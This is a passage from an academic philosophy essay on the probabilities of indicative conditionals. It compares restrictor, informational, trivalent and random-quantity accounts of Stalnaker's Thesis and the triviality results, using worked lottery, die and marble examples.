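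He also argues against treating the sentence as expressing one proposition before the announcement and another afterwards. People can be wrong about what must be the case, he says, so a person's own information cannot determine which proposition such a sentence expresses. But he admits he has no definitive answer to an appeal to context. He concludes most firmly that Kratzer's followers face the same choices as anyone else who thinks conditionals express propositions. This seems right, because the restriction of overt operators blocks Lewis's proof for sentences like "the probability that if A, B is 1/2", but not when a silent operator has already turned the conditional into a proposition.

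### Degrees of belief as restricted operators

Vandenburgh objects that Charlow puts "if A, must B" inside P as a single unit, which the restrictor view forbids. Charlow can answer that Anna's degree of belief is not a word in a sentence, so rules about how if-clauses combine with words don't apply when she silently considers Ben's claim and asks herself how much she believes it.

Vandenburgh therefore extends the principle from language to thought. He proposes that whenever someone evaluates a conditional against a range of possibilities, the antecedent restricts that range. Anna's confidence in Ben's sentence is her confidence that ticket 1 won once she has set ticket 3 aside, much as Ramsey described. The equation then holds for degrees of belief as well as for sentences about probability, and the steps that Charlow borrows from Lewis and Bradley fail in the same way as before.

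This is consistent, but the wider principle needs its own evidence. The behavior of "usually" and "most" is evidence about how clauses fit together in a sentence, and it doesn't settle how people form beliefs. Evidence for the principle has to come from judgments like 1/2 in the lottery and 1/13 for the ace of spades, the same judgments that Stalnaker wanted to explain. The principle also leaves very little role for the silent "must". If "must" were part of what Ben's sentence means, we would expect Anna's confidence in the sentence to be her confidence in the "must" claim at least sometimes.

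### A moderate version

In his 2022 paper, Charlow considers a compromise in which if-clauses restrict visible operators, as Kratzer says, but where no operator is visible, the silent one is a conditional like Stalnaker's instead of "must". A bare conditional then expresses a proposition that can have a middling probability. Its probability equals P(B|A) whenever the conditional has the same truth value as B wherever A is true and is probabilistically independent of A. Charlow thinks both conditions hold in the marble example, so the prediction has a probability of 8/9.

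A defender of this version can accept that the equation fails in the problem cases. The three-world lottery contains no proposition that meets both conditions, so it is not a counterexample to the restricted claim. The equation also does not have to hold after someone learns "not B", because the conditional is then no longer independent of A.

But Charlow finds that triviality returns with a premise weaker than Stalnaker's Thesis. After hearing the prediction about the marble, someone could reasonably reply, "If the marble isn't red, there's no chance that will be true." Suppose "that" refers to the conditional proposition. Then P(A → B|not B) is 0, so "A → B and not B" has probability 0, and anyone who supposes that the conditional is true must be certain that the marble is red. This is absurd, since the marble may turn out to be small and blue. In the six orderings of the lottery tickets,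 the corresponding probability is 1/4, so a theory built on such orderings has to explain why people would say 0.

Charlow's own solution is to deny that a conditional and its consequent are objects of the same kind. "The marble is red" is true or false of worlds, while the conditional is true or false of ways of assigning probabilities to worlds. No single probability function applies to both, so Stalnaker's Thesis isn't well formed. To get 8/9, Charlow has the listener compare two conclusions one could draw from the marble's being big, that it is red and that it isn't, and be eight times as confident in the first. But that ratio comes from the contents of the urn, and his account of "if" doesn't require the listener to use it, so the account allows the right answer but doesn't predict it.

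### Restriction without a silent operator

Ciardelli derives the number by removing the silent "must". In his theory, one evaluates a sentence relative to a body of information and an attitude, which may be full acceptance, treating the sentence as possible, or accepting it at least to some degree x. An if-clause restricts only the information, while "must", "might" and "probably" set only the attitude.

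When Ben asserts his conditional, he proposes that everyone fully accept it. One fully accepts "if A, B" when B is true in all the A-worlds that one's information leaves open. This is why an asserted conditional seems to contain a "must". The requirement that B be true in all these worlds comes from asserting the conditional, so it does not apply when Anna only asks how probable the sentence is.

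Ciardelli defines the probability of a sentence as the highest degree to which the information supports it. For a sentence about tickets, this is its ordinary probability. Anna's information supports a simple conditional "if A, B" to degree x exactly when her information restricted to A supports B to degree x, which holds exactly when P(B|A) is at least x. The highest such x is P(B|A), so Ben's sentence has a probability of 1/2. "If ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 must have won" has a probability of 0, because "must" resets the attitude to full acceptance, and Anna's restricted information doesn't fully support "ticket 1 won".

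The theory also explains why "it might be that if Alice left, she went to London" means the same as "if Alice left, it might be that she went to London". If the conditional contained a silent "must", the first sentence would mean that it may be necessary for her to have gone to London if she left, and nobody understands it that way. And because "probably" can apply to the whole conditional, we can make sense of "that is probable" without breaking up what the speaker said.

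Probabilities defined this way do not obey the law of total probability for conditionals. Hájek would say that they are not really probabilities. Ciardelli replies that probability theory is about events, or propositions, so we should not expect its laws to hold for every sentence. Critics may call his quantity "likelihood" if they prefer, as long as it is what speakers estimate when they call a sentence 60 per cent probable. This reasonably answers the complaint about the name, but his formal language covers only part of English. It does not allow conditionals in antecedents, so the theory gives no probability for Bacon's sentence about the vases that broke if dropped. It also does not allow conditionals to be combined with "and" or "or".

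### A counterexample to modus tollens

Some familiar inferences fail when conditionals contain words for probability. An example is this argument about the lottery: "If ticket 1 or 2 won, it is at least 50 per cent likely that ticket 1 won. It is not at least 50 per cent likely that ticket 1 won. Therefore, neither ticket 1 nor ticket 2 won." The argument seems to be an instance of modus tollens, the inference from "if A, B" and "not B" to "not A". Both premises are correct, since the probability that ticket 1 won is 1/2 given that ticket 1 or 2 won, and 1/3 without that condition, but the conclusion doesn't follow.

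Yalcin's *A Counterexample to Modus Tollens* (2012) describes an urn with 100 marbles. Of the 40 big ones, 30 are red and 10 are blue. Of the 60 small ones, 10 are red and 50 are blue. If a marble drawn at random is big, it is likely red (probability 3/4). The marble is not likely red overall, because only 40 of the 100 are red. Modus tollens would let us conclude from these two claims that the marble isn't big, but that conclusion doesn't follow.

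One could try to save modus tollens by moving "likely" to the front, so that the first premise becomes "it is likely that if the marble is big, it is red". The argument would then no longer be an instance of modus tollens. Yalcin answers that "likely" cannot always move to the front. Suppose we are told that if Sally is at the party, Isaac is there and Steve probably is too. Once we learn that Sally is there, we can conclude that Isaac is there. With "probably" at the front, we could conclude only that Isaac is probably there.

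The lottery version also shows that the if-clause has to change what the probability operator measures, a point that goes beyond Yalcin's text. Suppose instead that "if" were a connective that obeyed modus ponens in every world and left the meaning of "likely" unchanged. In a world where ticket 2 won, the antecedent of the first premise is true, so "it is at least 50 per cent likely that ticket 1 won" would have to be true for the premise to be true. But the probability is 1/3 in every world, so the premise would be false in that world, although it is plainly correct whichever ticket won.

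On Kratzer's account, the if-clause restricts the probability operator by filling its first place. The argument is then not an instance of modus tollens, because the first premise does not contain "it is likely red" as a part that the second premise could negate. Yalcin thinks this counts against modus tollens rather than defending it. If the operator belongs with the if-clause, the consequent can only be "it is red". But then "if the marble is big, it is likely red" and "the marble is big" would entail "it is red" by modus ponens, which is absurd. On this view, there is no single conditional connective to which the traditional rules could apply, only various operators with their own logics.

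The rules are easier to understand in terms of what a person accepts. Modus ponens is safe in the sense that someone who accepts the conditional and is certain that the marble is big must also accept that it is likely red. She has already restricted her information to the big marbles, so the if-clause removes nothing more. Someone who accepts both premises of the other argument cannot be certain that the marble is big, but may still think it quite possible.

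This shows that if-clauses restrict operators, but not that restricting is all they do. Gillies (2010), in *Iffiness*, defends the older view that "if" expresses a two-place conditional operator, against the argument from words like "might" and "must". Boylan, in *How Conditionals Restrict*, gives a semantics in which "if" is an operator that also shifts the worlds that modal words in the consequent range over, and derives the observed restriction from its logic. Mandelkern thinks that conditionals with complex modal consequents are hard for Stalnaker's own theory and naturally motivate a restrictor approach. If the same word can be both a connective and a restrictor, the facts about "usually" and "likely" are compatible with a conditional proposition, and the dispute over its probability depends on bare conditionals like Ben's.

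## Conditionals without ordinary truth values

Ben's sentence, "if ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won", contains no word for probability that its if-clause could restrict. Ernest Adams and Dorothy Edgington think that it has a probability of 1/2 anyway. They deny that it is true or false in every world, so they don't need a set of worlds whose probability is 1/2. For them, the probability of a conditional is the probability of its consequent on the supposition of its antecedent. Hájek's counting argument doesn't refute this view, because its defenders don't claim that any of the eight propositions about the lottery has a probability of 1/2. But these probabilities violate some of the standard laws of probability, and defenders have to explain which ones and why.

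### A die and two answers

Ciardelli and Ommundsen, who defend an updated version of the view, look for the laws that fail by working through a triviality proof with a concrete case. A fair die has been rolled, but nobody has seen the result. One, two and three count as low, and four, five and six count as high.

1. "If the outcome was low, it was a two" has a probability of 1/3.
2. "If the die landed even, then if the outcome was low, it was a two" is certain, because two is the only outcome that is both even and low.
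3. In standard probability theory, P(X|Y) is at most P(X)/P(Y), because "X and Y" is never more probable than X. If X is the conditional in line 1 and Y is "the outcome was even", the limit is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3.

If the equation also holds for conditionals with conditional consequents, the sentence in line 2 must have a probability of 1 and also a probability of at most 2/3. Some theorists therefore restrict the equation to simple conditionals, and others reject Import-Export. Ciardelli and Ommundsen object that the equation and Import-Export give the right answers here, 1/3 and 1, and that only the limit in line 3 is wrong. The law of total probability fails in the same example. The conditional in line 1 has a probability of 1 given an even outcome and 0 given an odd one, which averages to 1/2, but its actual probability is 1/3.

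These failures make sense if the conditional's probability is a share of the low outcomes. Supposing something with a probability of 1/2 can at most double a proposition's probability. But supposing that the outcome was even removes one and three, the only outcomes that count against the conditional, so its probability triples from 1/3 to 1.

Ciardelli and Ommundsen use the same idea against Vann McGee's counterexample to the equation. Murdoch has drowned, apparently by accident. A man who is probably Sherlock Holmes, but may be a fraud, tells you that it was murder, that Brown almost certainly did it, and that if Brown didn't, someone else did. McGee reasons that "if Brown didn't kill Murdoch, someone else did" is very probable, since the man is probably Holmes, and if he is, the conditional is certain. But the conditional probability can be low, because if Brown is innocent, the man may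 well be a fraud and the death an accident. McGee infers that the conditional is likely because it is certain given something likely. This kind of inference works for ordinary propositions but fails for conditionals, even in the lottery. "Ticket 2 lost" has a probability of 2/3, and given that ticket 2 lost, Ben's conditional is certain, yet the conditional's probability is only 1/2. Since nobody has conflicting intuitions about the lottery, this makes it easier to believe that McGee's reasoning contains a mistake.

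Adams used the ratio formula to extend probabilities from factual sentences to simple conditionals. Ciardelli and Ommundsen start instead from a set of weighted worlds and treat supposing A as conditionalizing on A. The ratio formula is then only a way to calculate the result for factual sentences. This allows them to say how probable a conditional is under a supposition. For example, Alice says of a fair die roll that if the outcome was low, it was a two, and Bob says that if it was high, it was a six. Given that the outcome was even, Alice is certainly right, and Bob has a 1/2 chance of being right. Adams's theory doesn't give these probabilities, because the ratio formula would need a probability for "the outcome was even, and if it was low, it was a two". McGee's extension of Adams's theory provides one, but it gives 5/9 for Alice and 4/9 for Bob.

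### Could the proposition vary instead?

A contextualist can also say that the conditional becomes certain once we suppose an even outcome because the supposition changes which proposition the sentence expresses. Ciardelli and Ommundsen reply that if we overhear Alice's guess and leave the room, we can still ask how probable it is that she was right, given that the outcome was even. The answer is 1, but our supposition can't change what she said earlier. They admit they have no conclusive objection to a relativist who assigns the remark a different proposition for each listener and each supposition.

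They also give an argument that doesn't depend on probabilities. Alice, Bea and Carla have each drawn one of three marbles, and each sees only her own. Alice has the red marble, Bea the blue and Carla the yellow. An observer says, "If Carla did not draw yellow, she drew blue." Alice can accept this because she knows that Carla doesn't have the red marble. Bea can reject it because she knows that Carla doesn't have the blue one. If the remark expressed a proposition, it would be true in every world compatible with Alice's information and false in every world compatible with Bea's. The actual world is compatible with both, so the proposition would be both true and false there.

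Someone who believes in fixed conditional propositions has to deny that Alice can be certain that ticket 1 won if ticket 3 lost. In the model with six orderings, for instance, knowing that ticket 1 or 3 won doesn't make this conditional certain, because ticket 2 may come next after ticket 3. This position is consistent, but Alice's reasoning seems flawless.

### True, false and void

Denying that conditionals ever have truth values creates a different problem. We naturally say that Ben was right if ticket 1 won and wrong if ticket 2 won. In *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals*, Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2022) follow Khoo in calling this the "hindsight problem" and point out that even Adams felt inclined to make such judgments.

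In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the theory of probability as degree of belief, proposed a view that accommodates them. On this view, a conditional is true if its antecedent and consequent are both true, false if its antecedent is true and its consequent false, and void if its antecedent is false, just as a conditional bet is called off if its condition isn't met. Ben's sentence is therefore true if ticket 1 won, false if ticket 2 won and void if ticket 3 won.

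A sentence that can be void needs a new definition of probability. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2024), in *Probability for Trivalent Conditionals*, use

P(X) = P(X is true) / (P(X is true) + P(X is false)).

For Ben's sentence this is 1/3 divided by 2/3, or 1/2. A sentence about tickets that contains no "if" is never void, so the denominator is 1 and the definition gives its ordinary probability.

They derive the definition from fair odds. If a sentence is void, the bettor gets the stake back, so the fair payout depends only on the ratio of the chance of truth to the chance of falsity. The conditional bet on the lottery was fair at even odds, so a winning one-dollar stake returns two dollars. The probability is the stake divided by the payout, or 1/2.

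### Conditionals inside conditionals

Extending this idea to all sentences requires rules for compounds with void parts. Égré and colleagues use the rules William Cooper published in 1968. Cooper treats a void antecedent as true, whereas de Finetti treated it as false. A conjunction with one void part takes the value of the other part, so it is void only if both parts are. This is called quasi-conjunction, and Adams had already used it to stipulate what conjunctions of conditionals mean.

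With these rules, every sentence has the same truth conditions as some sentence with at most one arrow, which joins two arrow-free sentences. Égré and colleagues call this the Reduction Theorem. By the Import-Export principle, "if A, then if B, C" reduces to "if A and B, C". For example, "if ticket 1 or 2 won, then if ticket 1 did not win, ticket 2 did" is true if ticket 2 won and void otherwise. Since it is never false, its probability is 1, as it should be. Goldstein and Santorio's objection to the unrestricted thesis relied on assuming that "ticket 1 or 2 won, and if ticket 1 did not win, ticket 2 did" is no more probable than its second half, which has a probability of 1/2. But as a quasi-conjunction, it is true if ticket 1 or 2 won, so its probability is 2/3. Dividing this by the probability that ticket 1 or 2 won, which is also 2/3, gives 1.

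If A, B and C contain no conditionals, Cooper's rule reduces a conditional in the antecedent to a material conditional. For example, it gives "if ticket 1 won if ticket 1 or 2 did, then ticket 1 won" the probability that ticket 1 won given that ticket 2 lost, which is 1/2. De Finetti's rule makes the sentence true if ticket 1 won and void otherwise, so it would be certain. Cooper's rule is clearly better here, because someone who accepts the antecedent can still think that ticket 3 won.

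Égré and colleagues define the probability of B given A as the probability of "if A, B", for all sentences A and B. Stalnaker's Thesis then holds without restriction, but partly by definition. This is more than a change of notation, because their conditional probability agrees with the usual ratio for factual sentences and obeys adapted versions of all of Popper's axioms except the multiplication rule.

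### Which step fails?

On this account, the conditional has the same truth conditions for everyone, before and after any announcement. People may conditionalize on whatever they learn, and Import-Export holds. The triviality proofs must therefore fail at a step that other defenders of the equation accept.

In Lewis's first proof, the probability of Ben's conditional is 1 given that ticket 1 won and 0 given that it lost. Égré and colleagues accept both values but reject Lewis's use of the law of total probability to combine them. The quasi-conjunction of Ben's conditional with "ticket 1 won" is true only if ticket 1 won, so its probability is 1/3. The quasi-conjunction with "ticket 1 lost" is false if ticket 1 or 2 won. If ticket 3 won, the conditional is void and the quasi-conjunction takes the truth value of "ticket 1 lost", which is true, so its probability is also 1/3. The two probabilities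 add up to 2/3, but the conditional's probability is 1/2. The multiplication rule also fails, because it would make the second quasi-conjunction's probability 0 × 2/3 = 0 instead of 1/3.

Hájek's argument about bold and moderate rules fails at an earlier step. He inferred that some of the conditional's probability lies outside the worlds where A and B are both true, because the conditional is more probable than "A and B". But a three-valued conditional is true only in those worlds. It is more probable than the conjunction because the worlds where it is void don't count against it. If Anna learns that ticket 1 lost, the probability of Ben's sentence drops to 0 along with the conditional probability, because the sentence is false if ticket 2 won and void if ticket 3 won.

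### One conjunction, three probabilities

Much of this depends on the rule for "and", and other theorists use different rules. We can compare the rules on the sentence "if ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won, and if ticket 2 or 3 won, ticket 2 won". Each conditional has a probability of 1/2.

| | Ticket 1 won | Ticket 2 won | Ticket 3 won | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | true | false | void | 1/2 |
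| Second half | void | true | false | 1/2 |
| Both, by the lower value | void | false | false | 0 |
| Both, by quasi-conjunction | true | false | false | 1/3 |
| Both, as a random quantity | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

De Finetti gave a conjunction the lower value of its two parts, ranking void between true and false. The conjunction is therefore void if ticket 1 won and false if ticket 2 or 3 won. It is never true, so its probability is 0 divided by 2/3, or 0.

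If ticket 1 won, the second half is void, so quasi-conjunction ignores it and the whole conjunction is true. The conjunction is false in the other two worlds and never void, so its probability is 1/3.

Angelo Gilio and Giuseppe Sanfilippo replace the value "void" with a number. They follow de Finetti's later work, in which, as Gilio, Over and colleagues (2023), in *On Trivalent Logics, Compound Conditionals, and Probabilistic Deduction Theorems*, explain, he distinguished three levels. Logic treats a sentence as true or false, a person may be uncertain which it is, and that uncertainty may have a degree. At the third level, a conditional is a quantity that is worth 1 if it is true, 0 if it is false, and its own fair price if it is void, because the bettor then gets the stake back. If the fair price of Ben's conditional is v, then

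v = (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) + (1/3 × v),

so v is 1/2. The void case is worth exactly what the conditional is worth overall.

A conjunction is then also a quantity. *Probabilistic inferences from conjoined to iterated conditionals* (Sanfilippo, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2017) defines its value as 1 if both parts are true and 0 if either is false. If one part is true and the other void, the conjunction is worth the probability of the void part. If both are void, it is worth its own fair price. In the example, ticket 1 makes the first part true and leaves the second void, so the conjunction is worth 1/2 in that world and 0 in the other two. Its expected value is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, which is also its probability in the six-ordering model, where it is true only in the ordering 1, 2, 3.

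Zero is easy to reject because it would mean that the speaker has no chance of being right, although nothing in the remark turns out to be wrong if ticket 1 won. The rule has a more general problem with sentences that divide the possibilities into cases. Égré and colleagues give the example of a prediction that John will go to the beach if the sun shines tomorrow and to the museum if it rains. If the sun shines and John goes to the beach, the speaker was right. But one half of the prediction is void whatever the weather, so the whole can never be true if it takes the lower of its two halves' values.

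Of the other two values, 1/3 seems right. The first half of the lottery sentence rules out ticket 2 and the second half rules out ticket 3, so the speaker has in effect picked ticket 1. The best evidence for quasi-conjunction comes from a sentence about a die, "if the outcome was even, it was two; and if it was odd, it was one". This seems true if the die landed on one or two and false otherwise, so its probability should be 1/3. Égré and colleagues report that experiments by Santorio and Wellwood (2023) support this judgment. Treating the conjunction as a random quantity gives only 1/9, because one and two each have a probability of 1/6 and each give the conjunction a value of 1/3.

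A lopsided lottery, however, supports the random quantities. Suppose ticket 1 had a 98 per cent chance of winning and tickets 2 and 3 had 1 per cent each. The original conjunction then has a probability of 0.98 by quasi-conjunction and 0.49 as a random quantity. Its second half, "if ticket 2 or 3 won, ticket 2 won", has a probability of only 1/2, and it would be strange to be almost certain of a conjunction that contains it. We may be asking two different questions. The speaker has a 98 per cent chance of not being wrong, but that is not a reason to believe both halves. In the fair lottery, 1/3 is the correct answer if "probable" means that the speaker will probably turn out to be right, but 1/6 is at least as good as a measure of how far Anna should believe both conditionals.

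### Which laws survive?

*Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (Gilio and Sanfilippo, 2023) tests four three-valued kinds of conjunction against the basic laws for ordinary events. None of them satisfies all the laws, but conjunctions defined as random quantities do. The table shows some of the differences, together with Import-Export.

| | Lower value | Quasi-conjunction | Random quantities |
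|---|---|---|---|
| A conjunction is never more probable than either part | holds | fails | holds |
| If two conditionals are certain, so is their conjunction | fails | holds | holds |
| P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) − P(X and Y) | fails | fails | holds |
| Import-Export | holds | holds | fails |

*Probabilistic Weak Contraposition*, which appeared in November 2026, is a recent example of what the random quantities can do. Contraposition is the inference from "if A, B" to "if not B, not A". It is valid for the material conditional, but the probability of its premise places no limits on that of its conclusion. *Probabilistic Weak Contraposition* adds a second premise, that B is not certain. If P(B|A) = x and P(not B) = y, with x + y above 1, the conclusion has a probability of at least

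(x + y − 1) / xy.

In the lottery, x is 1/2 and y is 2/3, so "if ticket 1 lost, ticket 2 lost too" has a probability of at least 1/6 divided by 1/3, or 1/2. Its exact probability is also 1/2. The paper proves that the same lower bound holds when conditionals replace A and B and expected values replace probabilities, so the formula for simple conditionals also applies to nested ones.

Treating conditionals as random quantities means giving up Import-Export. *Probabilities of conditionals and previsions of iterated conditionals* rejects this principle to avoid Lewis's conclusion, whereas Égré and colleagues keep it and reject the multiplication rule. With random quantities, Ben's conditional has an expected value of 1/4 given that ticket 1 lost, not 0, and the law of total probability gives the correct 1/2. But in some cases this approach keeps the standard laws by giving a value below 1 to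 a sentence that sounds certain. For example, "if ticket 1 or 2 won, then if ticket 1 did not win, ticket 2 did" gets only 3/4.

They also make the conditional depend on the believer. If ticket 3 won, Ben's sentence has the value 1/2 for Anna and 2/3 for Ben, who thinks the lottery favoured ticket 1. Égré and colleagues object that this reverses the usual order of explanation, in which a sentence's probability depends on when it is true. The equation for the fair price determines the number, so it is not arbitrary, but Anna and Ben no longer assign different probabilities to the same thing.

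### The cost of embedding

Lewis objected that if conditionals don't express propositions, we need a new account of every word that can combine with them. Ciardelli and Ommundsen reply that we need one anyway, because questions don't express propositions either, and we can still join them with "and", as in "where are you going, and when will you come back?" They also think the standard account makes wrong predictions about conditionals. "If the die landed even, it landed on two, and if it landed odd, it landed on one or three" is a roundabout way of saying that the outcome was low, so its probability should be 1/2, although its first half has a probability of only 1/3. But they don't give a rule for calculating such values, and they describe the problem as open for theories that evaluate sentences against a body of information.

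The three-valued theory provides a rule, but it has trouble with conditionals in antecedents. In an example of Edgington's, a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, and there is a 50 per cent chance that it was flipped. We learn that if it was flipped, it landed heads. Edgington and Khoo think that we should now be certain that it has two heads. On the three-valued account, we have learned only that it either was not flipped or landed heads, which had a probability of 3/4. The probability of two heads therefore rises from 1/2 to only 2/3 (1/2 divided by 3/4).

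Égré and colleagues explain the stronger judgment by our assumption that someone who tells us such a thing has probably examined the coin. This is plausible for reports, but less so for Bacon's example of a vase "that broke if dropped". If nobody dropped the vase, this description is void whether or not the vase is fragile. Cooper's rule treats a void antecedent as true, so the description does not exclude the shatter-proof vases. Yet it seems to pick out the fragile ones, even though no speaker's knowledge is involved.

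Modus ponens also fails when its conclusion is a conditional and its premises are uncertain. The premise "if ticket 1 or 2 won, then if ticket 1 did not win, ticket 2 did" is certain, and the premise "ticket 1 or 2 won" has a probability of 2/3. The quasi-conjunction of the premises also has a probability of 2/3, but the conclusion, "if ticket 1 did not win, ticket 2 did", has a probability of only 1/2. Someone who is certain of both premises must still be certain of the conclusion. Égré and colleagues therefore use one logic for certain premises and another for uncertain ones, much as van Fraassen did for other reasons. This seems a minor drawback, since people do hesitate to draw such conclusions from premises they think are merely likely.

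### Are these still probabilities?

Lewis saw nothing to gain from calling a quantity a probability if it doesn't obey the laws of probability. Ciardelli and Ommundsen compare the word "probability" with "consequence". Logicians who reject some classical laws still offer theories of consequence, because people had an idea of what follows from what before there was any logic. People also called things likely or unlikely before there were axioms for probability, and they describe conditionals this way too. On this view, standard probability theory is correct about propositions, but speakers apply the word "probability" to more than propositions.

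Hájek's complaint that conditionals without truth values have only "quasi-probabilities" is harder to answer by appealing to usage. He asked what it could mean for two such sentences to be incompatible, and how to assign a value to "either ticket 1 won if ticket 1 or 2 did, or ticket 3 won if ticket 2 or 3 did". In the three-valued theory, two conditionals are incompatible if they can't both be true, and their probabilities add up in the usual way if they are also void in the same worlds. Hájek's disjunction is true if ticket 1 or 3 won and false if ticket 2 won, so its probability is 2/3. Treating conditionals as random quantities gives the same result, because each half has a probability of 1/2 and their conjunction has a value of 1/3, and 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. So there is a workable theory of such compounds, although its laws are weaker in the three-valued version.

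One can still object, in Hájek's spirit, to giving conditionals special treatment. Every other declarative sentence seems to get its probability from the worlds where it is true, so making an exception for the troublesome kind looks like a way to protect the equation. Ciardelli and Ommundsen answer that conditionals are not the only exception. Sentences with "might" and "probably" lead to similar triviality results, and philosophers had independent reasons to doubt that these express ordinary propositions. They know of no such results for sentences whose factual status nobody has questioned. This makes the exception less arbitrary, but it also affects words other than "if", since under quasi-conjunction a sentence with "and" can be more probable than one of its parts when a part is a conditional.
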